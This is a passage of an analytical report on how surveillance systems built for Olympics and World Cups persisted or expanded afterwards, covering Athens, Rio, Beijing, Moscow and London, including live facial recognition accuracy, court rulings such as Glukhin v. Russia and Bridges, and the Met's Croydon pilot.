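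SAIC and its partners had fitted cameras to 1,250 concrete columns around Athens. The software meant to integrate them with the rest of the system failed, but the cameras could still send pictures without it, so the city kept the simpler and more durable part of what it had ordered. Samatas (2008), in *From thought control to traffic control*, calls the cameras a "dowry" and describes resistance to using them after the Games, even for traffic. Samatas attributes the resistance mainly to memories of the Greek police state, when the authorities watched people for their political opinions.

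The Greek data protection authority let the cameras stay but limited how the police could use them. After the bombings in London on 7 July 2005, the Greek police asked to use 293 street cameras against crime. SecurityInfoWatch's *Greek Authorities* (2005) reports that the authority refused on 2 August but allowed the police to keep using the cameras for traffic management until 24 May 2006. Anarchist groups opposed to the cameras had damaged or destroyed more than 50 street cameras in the previous year.

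The authority's permit limited the cameras to a single purpose and set an expiry date. The police therefore had to return for permission, which is more than most host cities required. But the equipment stayed in place, so the police could apply again whenever circumstances changed. Officers who received the pictures for traffic purposes could also see a demonstration in the same street, and Rodriguez and Bowe describe a report that found the police using the cameras this way. The dispute ended when the authority's head and deputies resigned. In 2007 Greece amended its data protection law to exempt surveillance cameras from the privacy provisions.

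This report classes the street cameras as first retained for traffic and then expanded. The other Olympic cameras are harder to classify. The 2005 ruling covered 293 cameras, while estimates of the whole Olympic system range from about 1,000 to 1,660. The larger figures probably include cameras at venues and ports.

### Rio: control rooms first, facial recognition later

Rio de Janeiro opened its city operations centre at the end of 2010, after floods and landslides that April had killed many people. The city had already been chosen to host the 2016 Games. The centre puts traffic managers, weather forecasters and emergency services in one building, with a wall of screens showing camera feeds. Brazil then built separate police command centres for the 2014 World Cup and the Olympics. In 2016 the city's centre dealt mostly with transport and the daily running of Rio, while the police centres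 coordinated the security forces.

Few people expected Rio's surveillance equipment to disappear after the Games. Market analysts cited by Rodriguez and Bowe predicted that Brazilian spending on video surveillance would rise from $125 million in 2011 to $363 million in 2016, and linked the growth to crime as well as the two tournaments. Brazil had no general law on personal data at the time. *Olympian Surveillance* (Hutchins and Andrejevic, 2021) quotes a commentator who wrote in 2016 that Rio's many cameras would remain and be used for ordinary policing. The paper presents this as part of Rio's security legacy, but it is a forecast from the year of the Games and should carry no more weight than the forecasts about London.

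The state's military police, who do most of the patrolling in Rio, first tried facial recognition on the city's streets in Copacabana during the 2019 carnival. That July, officers there detained a woman whom the software had wrongly matched with a wanted person who was already in prison. A more accurate algorithm would have fixed the false match but not the outdated watchlist. One case is not enough to measure the system's precision, and neither is a count of arrests, which police forces often publish.

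Four years later, Brazil's General Sports Law of June 2023 required stadiums that hold more than 20,000 people to identify spectators biometrically at the entrance, and gave them up to two years to comply. That deadline passed in June 2025, so biometric entry is a standing legal duty in 2026. Usually, fans register their faces when they buy a ticket, and a camera at the turnstile checks that the right person is using it. This is closer to Tokyo's accreditation check than to live facial recognition. But if the police can compare the same faces with a list of wanted people, the turnstile camera also serves as live facial recognition, and spectators have no practical way to tell.

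### Did the Games cause the later systems?

An event could lead to a later surveillance system that the city would never have had otherwise, or it could just make that system cheaper by leaving behind cameras, cables and a control room. The saving doesn't matter much if the authorities would have paid the full price anyway.

The stadium rule is poor evidence that the Games were the cause. It applies throughout Brazil, including in cities that hosted no World Cup or Olympic events, and legislators passed it seven years after the Olympics. Facial recognition in Copacabana better fits the explanation that existing equipment made a new system cheaper, because police who already have cameras, a control room and trained operators mainly need software and a watchlist. But many police forces were interested in facial recognition by 2019, and Rio's high crime rate would have made it an obvious customer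 even without the Games. Brazil would be a good place to test whether hosting mattered, because twelve cities hosted World Cup matches in 2014 and others of similar size did not. If the tournament made the difference, the host cities should have adopted facial recognition sooner or for less money.

The order of events in London is evidence against the Games having had a strong effect on surveillance. Newham had facial recognition fourteen years before the Games, and the Lambeth control room opened five years before them. The largest documented addition to the number-plate network came from cameras that Transport for London had bought to charge drivers. Funding for the Games paid for better connections between systems that London already had.

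Athens provides the strongest evidence that the Games caused lasting surveillance. The city had little similar equipment before, the Games paid for a very large purchase, and so many Greeks objected to the cameras that it is hard to imagine a government buying them for everyday policing. Even there, the Games explain only why the cameras were on the street in 2005, and the police asked for wider powers to use them because of an attack in another country.

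## Event security built without an end date: Beijing and Moscow

The governments in Beijing and Moscow were already planning camera networks that reached well beyond the venues, and the events gave them a deadline, extra money and a place to try out new equipment. No law or permit set an end date for these systems, so nobody had to vote on keeping them, whereas the Greek police had to go back to a regulator when the permit for their Olympic cameras ran out. Most of the Chinese and Russian equipment falls outside the strict definition of a temporary deployment, since officials never presented it as ending with the event. The exceptions are Russia's identity card for World Cup spectators and the phone app for the 2022 Winter Olympics, which officials introduced for people attending those events.

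### Beijing's cameras in 2008

Beijing's Olympic cameras belonged to a citywide programme called the Grand Beijing Safeguard Sphere. Security Magazine estimates that it cost 50 billion yuan ($6.5 billion) between 2001 and 2008, mostly for video monitoring. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *China's Olympic-Sized Security Investment*, which summarises a trade association's report, the programme also covered housing, public spaces, traffic hubs and important companies, and city police monitored the footage. Officials spent another $300 million on security specifically for the Games, less than 5% of the larger sum. But Beijing won the right to host in 2001, the year the programme began, so the $6.5 billion cannot be entirely separated from the Olympics.

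The number of cameras in Beijing is uncertain. SecureIDNews' *China to use surveillance and face recognition to stop activists at Olympics* (2008) cites a Los Angeles Times figure of roughly 300,000 already installed in the city. MoneyWeek's *Profit from Big Brother’s embrace of the Olympics* reports that Beijing and Shanghai would "eventually" have 250,000 to 300,000, so the 300,000 figure may be a target that journalists later repeated as a count.

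Chaoyang district had 13 of the 31 Olympic venues. *Governing Security at the 2008 Beijing Olympics* (Yu, Klauser and Chan, 2009) cites Chinese media reports that 2,000 extra cameras, some with software for reading faces and number plates, brought 54.2% of the district under surveillance. To cover that share of Chaoyang's roughly 460 square kilometres, each of the 2,000 cameras would have had to watch about 12 hectares, so the percentage presumably includes older cameras or rests on a generous estimate of what a camera covers. SecureIDNews reported just before the opening ceremony that the face software could not read a quickly moving face, which would have made it nearly useless on a crowd.

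Foreign companies supplied much of the technology. Yu and colleagues list Honeywell, Panasonic, Philips and Siemens among the suppliers, along with Chinese firms such as Tsinghua Tongfang, which equipped one of the gymnasiums. Honeywell reportedly built a system that let the police search camera images from around the venues for suspicious objects and behaviour, an early form of algorithmic video surveillance. According to a New York Times report that Friends of Falun Gong reposted as *China Finds American Allies for Security*, IBM planned to install software in Beijing that would catalogue people and their behaviour, but declined to answer questions about it. Beijing also sent 39 police officers to Greece to learn from the Athens security model, whose central command system had failed.

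Other Chinese cities were building camera networks at the same time. MoneyWeek describes a Safe Cities Programme, begun in 2006, to put surveillance systems in 660 cities, few of which would ever host an Olympic event. In Guangzhou, engineers were customising a network of 2,000 cameras in one neighbourhood as the first step towards 250,000 across the city, with the 2010 Asian Games as the deadline. The national programmes continued after both events. In 2015 the central government called for cameras to cover all important public areas by 2020, a policy usually known as Sharp Eyes.

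Beijing's Olympic camera network almost certainly stayed after the Games, but no public inventory shows which cameras remained or what the police used them for. In August 2008 a trade magazine, quoted in Planetizen's *A Struggle Between Security and Civil Rights at Beijing's Olympics* (2008), stated that the most advanced video monitoring would stay. Yu and colleagues left later use as an open question. The magazine's statement is a forecast, like most of those about London, but it is more likely to be right because a government that wants cameras in every city has little reason to take them down in its capital.

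### The social credit claim

China's social credit system is a loose collection of official records, ratings and blacklists meant to make people and companies meet their legal and financial obligations. The documents suggest that its origins predate the 2008 Games, which some commentators credit for the system. The Communist Party's congress in 2002 had already called for a social credit system suited to a market economy. In 2007 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidance that gave priority to records of loans, taxes, contracts and product quality. The national plan for the system followed in 2014.

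The system also depends mainly on files that courts, tax offices and regulators keep, and these don't require cameras. Nobody seems to have shown that the Games led to the system by accustoming people to being monitored. Yu and colleagues report that ten million people signed pledges to help with Olympic security, but a pledge to watch one's neighbourhood during the Games is very different from a blacklist of people who ignore court judgments.

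### My2022 and the closed loop

The organisers of the 2022 Winter Olympics kept participants in a "closed loop" of venues, hotels and transport, apart from the rest of Beijing, to stop the coronavirus from spreading. ITPro's *IOC defends China Olympics app after 'devastating flaw' revealed* reports that everyone attending had to download the My2022 app 14 days before leaving for China and use it to report their health daily. The app was separate from the health codes that Chinese residents carried on their phones.

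Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined the My2022 app before the Games. An app normally checks a server's certificate, a digital identity document, before sending confidential data. My2022 failed to check some certificates, so an attacker on the same network could pose as the real server. In *Cross-Country Exposure*, Knockel (2022) found that the attacker could access voice messages and files, or display fake instructions to the user. Customs health forms, which contained passport details and medical and travel histories, were also vulnerable. The app also contained an inactive censorship list, which Knockel told Mind Matters (2022) could be turned on with "the flick of a switch".

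It isn't clear whether the security flaws were intentional, according to a New York Times report summarised in Citizen Lab's *Security Flaws Seen in China's Mandatory Olympics App for Athletes* (2022). Carelessness seems more likely because, as Knockel pointed out, users were already sending their data directly to the Chinese government, so it had no need for a flaw that exposed the same data to strangers. SecureWorld (2022) adds that the insecure transmission may have broken China's privacy laws.

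The closed loop and the duty to use the app both ended with the Games. The closed loop was expensive and inconvenient to run and served no purpose once the athletes had gone home, so the authorities had none of the usual reasons for keeping it. There doesn't seem to be a public record of whether anyone deleted the passport and medical details.

### Russia's fan card

Russia's fan card, or Fan ID, is a personal document that spectators need in addition to a ticket. Russia introduced it for the 2017 Confederations Cup and used it again at the 2018 World Cup and the Euro 2020 matches in St Petersburg (The Moscow Times, 2022). The card also let foreign visitors enter the country without a visa. It was first extended after the World Cup final, when President Putin announced that the 806,000 holders could keep travelling to Russia without a visa until the end of 2018 (The Moscow Times, 2018).

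Russia brought back the Fan ID card for domestic football without an end date. On 17 December 2021 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, voted to require it at Premier League matches from June 2022. Tarasewicz notes that the authorities may refuse an application because of earlier breaches of public order, so they can use the card to ban people. Applicants upload a photograph to the government's services portal and then prove their identity in person, according to *How to issue a Fan ID* (2023) by Tatarstan's Ministry of Digital Development. The Village reported that the sports ministry also proposed cameras that would collect spectators' biometric data and identify them through the card during a match.

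Many fans objected. A supporters' group in Rostov called the card another tool of "already pervasive and excessive control", and groups across the country threatened to boycott matches. By the summer of 2026 the league had counted 3.869 million cards, about 940,000 of them from the latest season (Соболев, 2026, *По итогам сезона РПЛ 2025/25 болельщики оформили почти миллион Fan ID*). Total attendance rose that season from 2.9 million to 3.2 million. The boycott evidently failed to end the scheme, but it's unclear from these figures whether the objectors came back or other people took their seats.

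In September 2026 the government extended the card again. *В Кубке России введут Fan ID на домашних стадионах клубов РПЛ* (2026), an article in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, reports that from 1 October fans would also need it for Russian Cup matches at the home grounds of Premier League clubs. Previously, the final was the only cup match that required it. The sports ministry said that the card had reduced offences at stadiums, but the article gives no figures. The fan card counts as expanded because a document for visitors to international tournaments is now required at ordinary matches.

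### Facial recognition in Moscow

Moscow already had live facial recognition on more than 3,000 cameras in September 2017, nine months before the World Cup. The Moscow Times' *Russia Tests Facial Recognition Cameras in Moscow Ahead of World Cup* (2018) mentions a 2014 government decree that set aside almost $3 billion for "Safe City", a surveillance programme that ran from 2012 to 2019 and included facial recognition. In April 2017, another decree required metro stations in the highest security category to have video systems that could identify wanted people at checkpoints. This was a general rule on transport security, so the end of the tournament did not affect it.

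The authorities next tried the technology in metro and railway stations near the World Cup stadiums, in a pilot that began in spring 2018. In May, The Moscow Times (2018) reported that the police had detained 42 repeat offenders at four metro stations in a month. The first match was still three weeks away, but the head of Sberbank, a bank with a stake in a facial recognition company, was already due to talk to Moscow's mayor about expanding the system.

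Those results are hard to interpret. *NtechLab Face Recognition System Prevents Sponsor’s Trophy Theft*, an account by Rostec, the state company that installed the system, credits it with more than 180 detentions in several cities. A Moscow official quoted by Biometric Update counted 12 people from federal wanted lists, eight pickpockets and 60 banned fans, a total of 80. Both counts could be right if the official meant only Moscow. But neither includes people the police stopped by mistake, so it is impossible to work out the system's precision. NtechLab, which made the software, still advertises the World Cup as a success, according to VSquare.

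By 1 September 2020, all of Moscow's roughly 175,000 cameras had live facial recognition. The city also used cameras to enforce quarantine that year, and police soon used them widely against protesters. Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow court cases and found that cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Only a few of the files directly mention a facial recognition algorithm, so the total is a better measure of camera use than of face matching. Some arrests came days after a rally. *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), by OVD-Info, a Russian group that gives protesters legal help, begins with a student whom police took from a dormitory on a Sunday morning in April 2021. According to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain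 protesters*, the group later counted 141 preventive detentions, in which police used facial recognition to find people who might protest in the future.

The system has since spread beyond Moscow. In August 2026 the mayor said that Sfera, a camera system for big transport sites, was running in 60 Russian regions and had led to the detention of more than 30,000 wanted people in a year, according to Вести.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*. He was leading the ruling party's election list at the time, and the figure again does not count the system's mistakes.

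### *Glukhin v. Russia*

The best documented case of facial recognition against a protester in Moscow began on 23 August 2019, when Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. The posts did not name him, but the police had his name within two days. On 30 August they arrested him at a metro station and, according to Glukhin, told him that the facial recognition cameras had identified him.

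Russian law lets a person demonstrate alone without telling the authorities, unless the demonstration involves a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided Glukhin's cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283. Glukhin took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled unanimously against Russia in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023).

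No document in the case showed that the police had used facial recognition, and the Russian government did not answer the court's direct question about it. Russian law did not require the police to record its use, so requiring full proof would have rewarded them for keeping no records. The court accepted Glukhin's account because nobody had offered another explanation for how the police had identified him so quickly, and because the government had defended itself by citing the decree on metro cameras.

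In considering whether the intrusion was justified, the court had strong doubts about the quality of the Russian law, which allowed the police to process biometric data in connection with any kind of judicial proceedings. The law did not limit the purposes or the people whom the police could target, and the government could not point to any procedure for authorising or supervising searches. The judges held that live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification. Glukhin had committed a minor administrative offence without endangering anyone, so the use of the technology did not meet a "pressing social need" and violated his right to private life. The arrest and fine also violated his freedom of expression. The court awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

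The judgment does not prohibit facial recognition. The court expressly declined to rule on the technology in general, and Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, takes the decision to mean that it is highly intrusive but not incompatible with fundamental rights. A government with detailed rules and a more serious offence to investigate might well win a similar case. The judgment seems to have changed little in Moscow. Russia had stopped communicating with the court in March 2022, and the court can hear complaints only about events before 16 September of that year. On 26 November 2026, Putin said the city's facial recognition had helped reduce crime, according to Москва 24's *Путин отметил, что система распознавания лиц в Москве помогла снизить преступность* (2026).

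### What outsiders can check

Outsiders know much more about Moscow's system than about Beijing's, largely because Russian institutions produce records that outsiders can use. Journalists can read court files, and for many years lawyers could take cases to the European Court of Human Rights. Moscow also publishes tenders. Human Rights Watch (2021) learned from one in August 2021 that the city wanted to upgrade the system police use to search its camera footage. Beijing also advertised its Olympic security contracts, in two newspapers and on two websites. But local companies told Yu and colleagues that unwritten rules lay behind the official procedures, and interviewees described informal deals between companies and officials.

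A data leak provided a rare outside measurement of the accuracy of Moscow's facial recognition system. Anna Kuznetsova, of the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, obtained a month of information about her own movements from 79 city cameras. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that it was correct in 71% of cases. This measure of precision covers only one person's face, which is too little to judge the whole system, but it is more than the city has published. Sources also differ on the number of cameras, from about 175,000 in September 2020 in the Strasbourg judgment to more than 105,000 in a later South China Morning Post report, *Moscow’s facial recognition cameras are identifying Navalny supporters*.

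My2022 was easier to study than either camera network because visitors had to install it on their own phones, which let researchers at Citizen Lab in Toronto examine a copy without anyone's permission. They could not see what happened to the data on the servers. People in mainland China may not be able to read Citizen Lab's report. GreatFire, a website that tests which pages China blocks, found it blocked there when it last checked, in January 2026.

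This difference in access can distort comparisons. The fact that hundreds of protest cases are documented in Moscow and few comparable ones in Beijing does not mean that Chinese police use their cameras more sparingly. Fewer Moscow cases may also be documented now that the Strasbourg court is closed to new Russian cases.

### Would the systems have been built anyway?

The camera networks would probably have been built without the events. China planned surveillance for hundreds of cities that hosted nothing, and Moscow had thousands of facial recognition cameras before the World Cup. Some doubt remains because Beijing won the right to host the Olympics in 2001 and Russia the World Cup in 2010, so preparations could have influenced both programmes from the start. Shanghai was supposed to get about as many cameras as Beijing without hosting the Games, but its usefulness as a comparison is limited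 because it had its own deadline, the 2010 World Expo. A better test would compare Beijing with large Chinese cities that had no such event, but nobody outside the government seems to have the necessary installation dates.

The events more plausibly changed where systems were installed first and how quickly. Chaoyang got its extra cameras in time for the Games, and the Moscow stations near the stadiums were among the first to get facial recognition. The earlier installation matters to people living in those areas, even if other districts caught up a few years later.

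The fan card is a less clear case. The idea did not come from the World Cup, because the Russian Premier League had already tested a similar card at a cup match in Kazan, where fans in one section were asked for their passport details. The league planned to introduce the card at every stadium and also initiated a draft law on identifying spectators. But fans did not need a card for league matches until 2022, after the government had used one at three international tournaments. By then, the league's own bosses were worried about a boycott.

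When the government extended the card in September 2026, Svetlana Zhurova, a member of the Duma, also used the World Cup to defend it. She said that opponents should remember how calmly they had got a card for the tournament, and that there had been "no problems" then (Зиновьев, 2026, *Журова посоветовала противникам карты болельщика вспомнить опыт ЧМ-2018*). She was using fans' earlier consent to a tournament measure as a reason to accept a permanent one, though her remark doesn't prove that fans had become used to the card.

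## From event trial to routine policing: live facial recognition in Britain

British police also first used live facial recognition on crowds at big events. They called this a trial, which implies that someone would review the results and might decide to stop. Ten years later, police use the technology on ordinary shopping streets, and Parliament has still not passed a law about it.

### Notting Hill and Cardiff

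The Metropolitan Police (the Met) tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival, a street festival in west London, in 2016 and 2017. The 2017 trial produced about 35 false matches, one accurate match and an "erroneous arrest", according to Sky News' *Police facial recognition trial led to 'erroneous arrest'* (2017), so about 3% of its matches were correct. The true share may have been lower, because all 35 errors came on one day, according to a 2018 press report in the AI Incident Database. The Met replied that such percentages were misleading because a person checks the software's matches.

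IAPP's *Investigation finds high level of inaccuracy from police use of facial recognition* reports that Big Brother Watch learned through freedom of information requests that the software had wrongly identified 102 people over the two carnivals. In 2017, the campaigner Silkie Carlo watched the screen for less than ten minutes and saw two alerts, both matching women with wanted men. In Security Sales & Integration's *London Police's Facial Recognition a Massive Failure at Recent Carnival*, Carlo asks what would come next if people tolerated the technology at Carnival.

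South Wales Police used similar software when about 170,000 people came to Cardiff for the Champions League final in June 2017. BBC News' *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League* reports 2,470 possible matches, of which 2,297 were wrong and 173 were right, a precision of 7%. If every visitor passed a camera exactly once, the software wrongly flagged about 1 in 74 of them.

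The force blamed "poor quality images" from other agencies, including UEFA and Interpol, and said that this was its first major use of the equipment. The chief constable said that officers had not acted on the wrong matches and that nobody was wrongly arrested. The later figures partly support the force's explanation. IAPP reports that the force had 2,685 matches from May 2017 to March 2018, 2,451 of them false. Excluding the final, 61 of 215 matches were right, a precision of 28%, so about seven in ten alerts still pointed to the wrong person. The BBC gives the same 28% as the force's improved "overall" accuracy, so that figure seems to leave out the final. With the final included, precision was 9%.

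Researchers at Cardiff University published an evaluation of the trial in 2018. They found that the software performed better after the force replaced its first algorithm, and they preferred the term "assisted" to "automated" facial recognition because officers still had to judge each match. By then the force had already moved beyond big events, having used the cameras on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017.

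### The London trials

The Met ran ten trials up to 2019 and let two University of Essex academics review them. Pete Fussey, a sociologist who had studied security at the London Olympics, joined the police at six trial sites, and Daragh Murray analysed the law. The University of Essex's *Who's watching you?* reports their best-known finding, that the software was correct in only 19% of cases.

That percentage comes from 42 alerts, of which Fussey and Murray could confirm eight as correct. Operators rejected 16 alerts as not credible. Officers stopped 22 people on the basis of the rest, and 14 of them were not the person on the watchlist. The human check that the Met had cited in its defence therefore removed errors, but most of the people officers stopped were still misidentified.

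The Met rejected many of the findings, including Fussey's reading of the accuracy figures, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. The two sides disagreed partly over whether to count errors as a share of all passers-by or of all alerts. Fussey and Murray used the share of alerts, which is more useful to officers deciding whether to stop somebody.

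The Met ended the trial period in January 2020, when it announced that it would start using the technology operationally. At Oxford Circus a few weeks later, the system scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight matches, one of them correct, according to The Verge Today's *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week*. Eight matches are too few to show that the software had got worse since the trials, but they don't suggest that it had improved.

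### *Bridges* and the rules that police wrote afterwards

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police with Liberty's support over its use of live facial recognition cameras on a shopping street and later at a protest. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. The judges found that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. They also found that the force had carried out an inadequate data protection assessment and had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

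However, the court rejected the argument that the scanning was disproportionate, and it did not say that Parliament had to legislate first. A police force could therefore fix the main defects by writing better rules for itself. The College of Policing issued national guidance, and the Met revised its own policy, most recently in September 2024. The trials began at events, but the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) describes three situations in which the Met's policy now allows live facial recognition: at crime hotspots and places where missing people are likely to be; in protective security operations, including major events; and where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will be present.

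A second legal challenge tested whether such rules were enough. In February 2024 the software matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers near London Bridge questioned Thompson and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Carlo, by then the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that the Met's policy still left officers free to use the cameras across much of London.

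The High Court dismissed the claim in April 2026. It held that the policy contains clear limits, with approval and oversight by senior officers, and called this "a far cry" from an individual officer's hunch. It also rejected the argument that the police can simply pick busy places, because they identify hotspots from crime data and intelligence, and many crowded streets don't qualify. But the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or challenge its use at major events. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, considers that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. An appeal is planned, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras*.

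### Croydon: from vans to lampposts

Until 2025 the Met carried its cameras in vans, which left after each operation. From October 2025 to March 2026, the force fixed cameras to lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street in Croydon, south London. Staff watched the pictures remotely, and the cameras were on only when officers were in the street to respond. The police drew up a new watchlist for each operation no more than 24 hours beforehand.

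The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition* reports 173 arrests over 24 operations. More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, and the system produced one false alert. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls were 21% lower. The Met said the results showed "why live facial recognition is such a powerful tool".

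The arrests show that the cameras find wanted people. One of those arrested had been unlawfully at large for over 20 years, so ordinary police work had evidently failed to find them. But an arrest count cannot show how many of the 173 people officers would have caught anyway, or how many arrests the same officers would have made on other duties. It is also weak evidence of any effect on crime. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests correspond to about 100 hours of operation, or roughly 2% of the six months. If the cameras cut crime by a tenth, most of that reduction must have come while they were off, because offenders were in custody or stayed away.

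To find out how much of Croydon's 10.5% fall in crime was due to the cameras, the Met would have needed to compare it with a similar town centre without them. If crime there had fallen by 8% over the same months, the cameras would account for only about 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall, and if it had fallen by 12%, for none. Some offenders may also have moved to neighbouring streets, in which case the drop in the high street would overstate the benefit to the borough. The Met also chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and areas picked when their crime is unusually high often improve by themselves.

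The comparison with the previous year is also flawed because the police were already using facial recognition vans in Croydon. The Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon*, a progress report from January 2026, counts 249 arrests from the technology there since the start of 2024. Just over 100 of them came from the pilot, so the vans presumably led to nearly 150. The fall in crime therefore measures, at best, the effect of adding fixed cameras to the vans.

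The same progress report promised an evaluation "in the coming months" and said there were "currently no plans to extend the pilot to other areas". When the Met published the final results, it announced that it would keep using the fixed cameras in Croydon. There doesn't seem to be a published evaluation with a comparison area, although one would not have been hard to arrange. The Met could have listed twenty hotspots, put cameras in ten chosen at random, and compared crime in the two groups.

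### The West End and Oxford Street

In June 2026 the Met announced that it would install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, and in more areas from 2027. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* presents this as building on the success of Croydon. The cameras are supposed to be static but not permanent, because the police can move them when crime patterns change. The head of New West End Company, which represents local businesses, called the plan a "pilot scheme" and said the company was exploring ways to fund it with the police. Private funding would weaken one of the few ordinary pressures to remove a system, because the police would save less by switching it off.

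Facial recognition vans scanned more than a million faces in Westminster over 34 deployments in 2025, according to Campbell-Lange's *Commissioner hails cut in homicide rate and use of 'facial recognition'*. Fixed cameras would scan far more people. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) describes dozens of them scanning hundreds of thousands of faces a day.

In August, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, proposed permanent facial recognition cameras on Oxford Street as part of a plan to close it to traffic, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition cameras to be installed in Oxford Street* (2026). Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), an issue of a surveillance newsletter, gives December 2026 as the switch-on date. Oxford Circus, where seven of eight alerts were wrong in 2020, is about halfway along the street.

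Live facial recognition has also spread to other forces and uses. Thames Valley Police first used it in Oxford in December 2025, with two vans from a national programme (Thames Valley Police and Crime Commissioner, *Thames Valley Police launches Live Facial Recognition technology*). The British Transport Police have been running trials at railway stations. In 2026 the Met used it in a protest operation for the first time, in Camden, near the Unite the Kingdom rally (Statewatch, *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*). The Home Office has published a policy for using it in immigration enforcement. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) cites a warning from the3million, a group for EU citizens in Britain, that errors in immigration records could lead to people being wrongly flagged.

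Another Met trial became public only because Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, kept asking questions. In February 2026 the mayor confirmed that officers were trying out handheld devices that can identify a person on the spot, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026).

### Accuracy, arrests and bias

Live facial recognition is far more accurate than it was during the trials.

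| Deployment | Alerts | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notting Hill Carnival, 2017 | about 36 | 1 | 3% |
| Champions League final, Cardiff, 2017 | 2,470 | 173 | 7% |
| Other South Wales deployments to March 2018 | 215 | 61 | 28% |
| London trials observed by Fussey and Murray | 42 | 8 | 19% |
| Oxford Circus, 2020 | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| All Met deployments, 2024–25 | 2,077 | 2,067 | 99.5% |

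False alerts have also become rarer per face scanned, falling from about 1 in 1,200 at Oxford Circus to 1 in 330,000 across the Met's deployments in 2024–25. In Croydon the rate was 1 in 470,000. Claims that the technology is hopelessly inaccurate rely on old figures. Better software probably explains much of the improvement, though a stricter matching threshold would also reduce false alerts.

Some caution about the 99.5% figure is reasonable because it depends on how the police decide that an alert was correct. Big Brother Watch says its observers saw alerts where officers did not stop the person, and that the Met sometimes recorded such matches as true without further checks. For the Met's earlier years, the group counted 150 false matches out of 175. But precision in 2024–25 would still be above 90% unless the Met had misclassified nearly 200 alerts.

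The Met also attributes more than 3,000 arrests in two years to live facial recognition, though Inside Croydon's *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (2026) points out that the force gives no figure for convictions. In Croydon, 193 of the 249 arrests up to January 2026, or 78%, had led to a charge or caution. The Met also says that nobody has ever been arrested because of a false alert. This could be true despite the "erroneous arrest" at Notting Hill if the software recognised the right person but the watchlist was out of date, as it was in the Copacabana case.

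A correct alert does not always lead to an arrest. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. Officers therefore let the other 79 go. The stops may still have been worthwhile as checks, but checking offenders is a different purpose from catching fugitives, and a watchlist for checks can be much longer.

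Critics cite the Met's own report as evidence of bias. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* (2025) says that 80% of the people wrongly flagged were Black, presumably eight of the ten in 2024–25. The choice of locations could have produced this pattern. The London Assembly's *New report Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* notes that more than half of the Met's deployments in 2024 were in areas with larger than average Black populations. In Thornton Heath, one of those areas, 40% of the population was Black. But if 40% of everyone scanned had been Black and the errors had fallen at random, the chance of eight or more among ten would be only about 1 in 80. The choice of locations therefore probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, although ten cases are very few.

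The police point to a 2023 test that found no false positives at thresholds of 0.64 or higher, the range the Met uses. That result is evidence of accuracy, but it can't show whether the false positives that do occur on the street affect different groups equally. Fussey disputes the claim that the research rules out bias at the Met's setting.

With around ten false alerts a year, though, errors are no longer the critics' best argument. Their more fundamental objection is that the system checks the identity of millions of people who have done nothing to attract suspicion, however accurate it is. Liberty (2026) made this objection to the Oxford Street plan. The public seems to hold mixed views, and people can support the technology while having concerns about it. The Met says that around 80% of Londoners support it, while *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports polling in which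 a majority raised concerns.

### Who could have stopped it

The heads of the two police forces had the first chance to stop, after the 2017 trials. None of the accounts mentions an error rate that they had agreed in advance to count as failure, so even 92% of matches being wrong could pass as a teething problem. Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, could have ordered the forces to stop processing people's faces. She called the inaccurate results a priority and said the police had to show that the technology was more effective than less intrusive methods, but the forces carried on.

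The Met's commissioner had another chance to stop in January 2020, after Fussey and Murray's review, but chose to begin operational use. After Croydon the decision again lay with the Met. It had designed the pilot, run it and announced the results, so stopping there would have meant arguing against its own success. The mayor sets the force's budget and could have made funding conditional on a proper evaluation, but he wanted more cameras.

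The courts had less power than the headlines about the two cases suggest, because judges decide only whether a policy is lawful. The High Court said expressly that it was not concerned with the merits of facial recognition as a policing tool. *Bridges* could have led South Wales Police to give up the technology, but every force could also learn from the ruling what its rules were missing, and adding those rules was much easier than abandoning a new technology.

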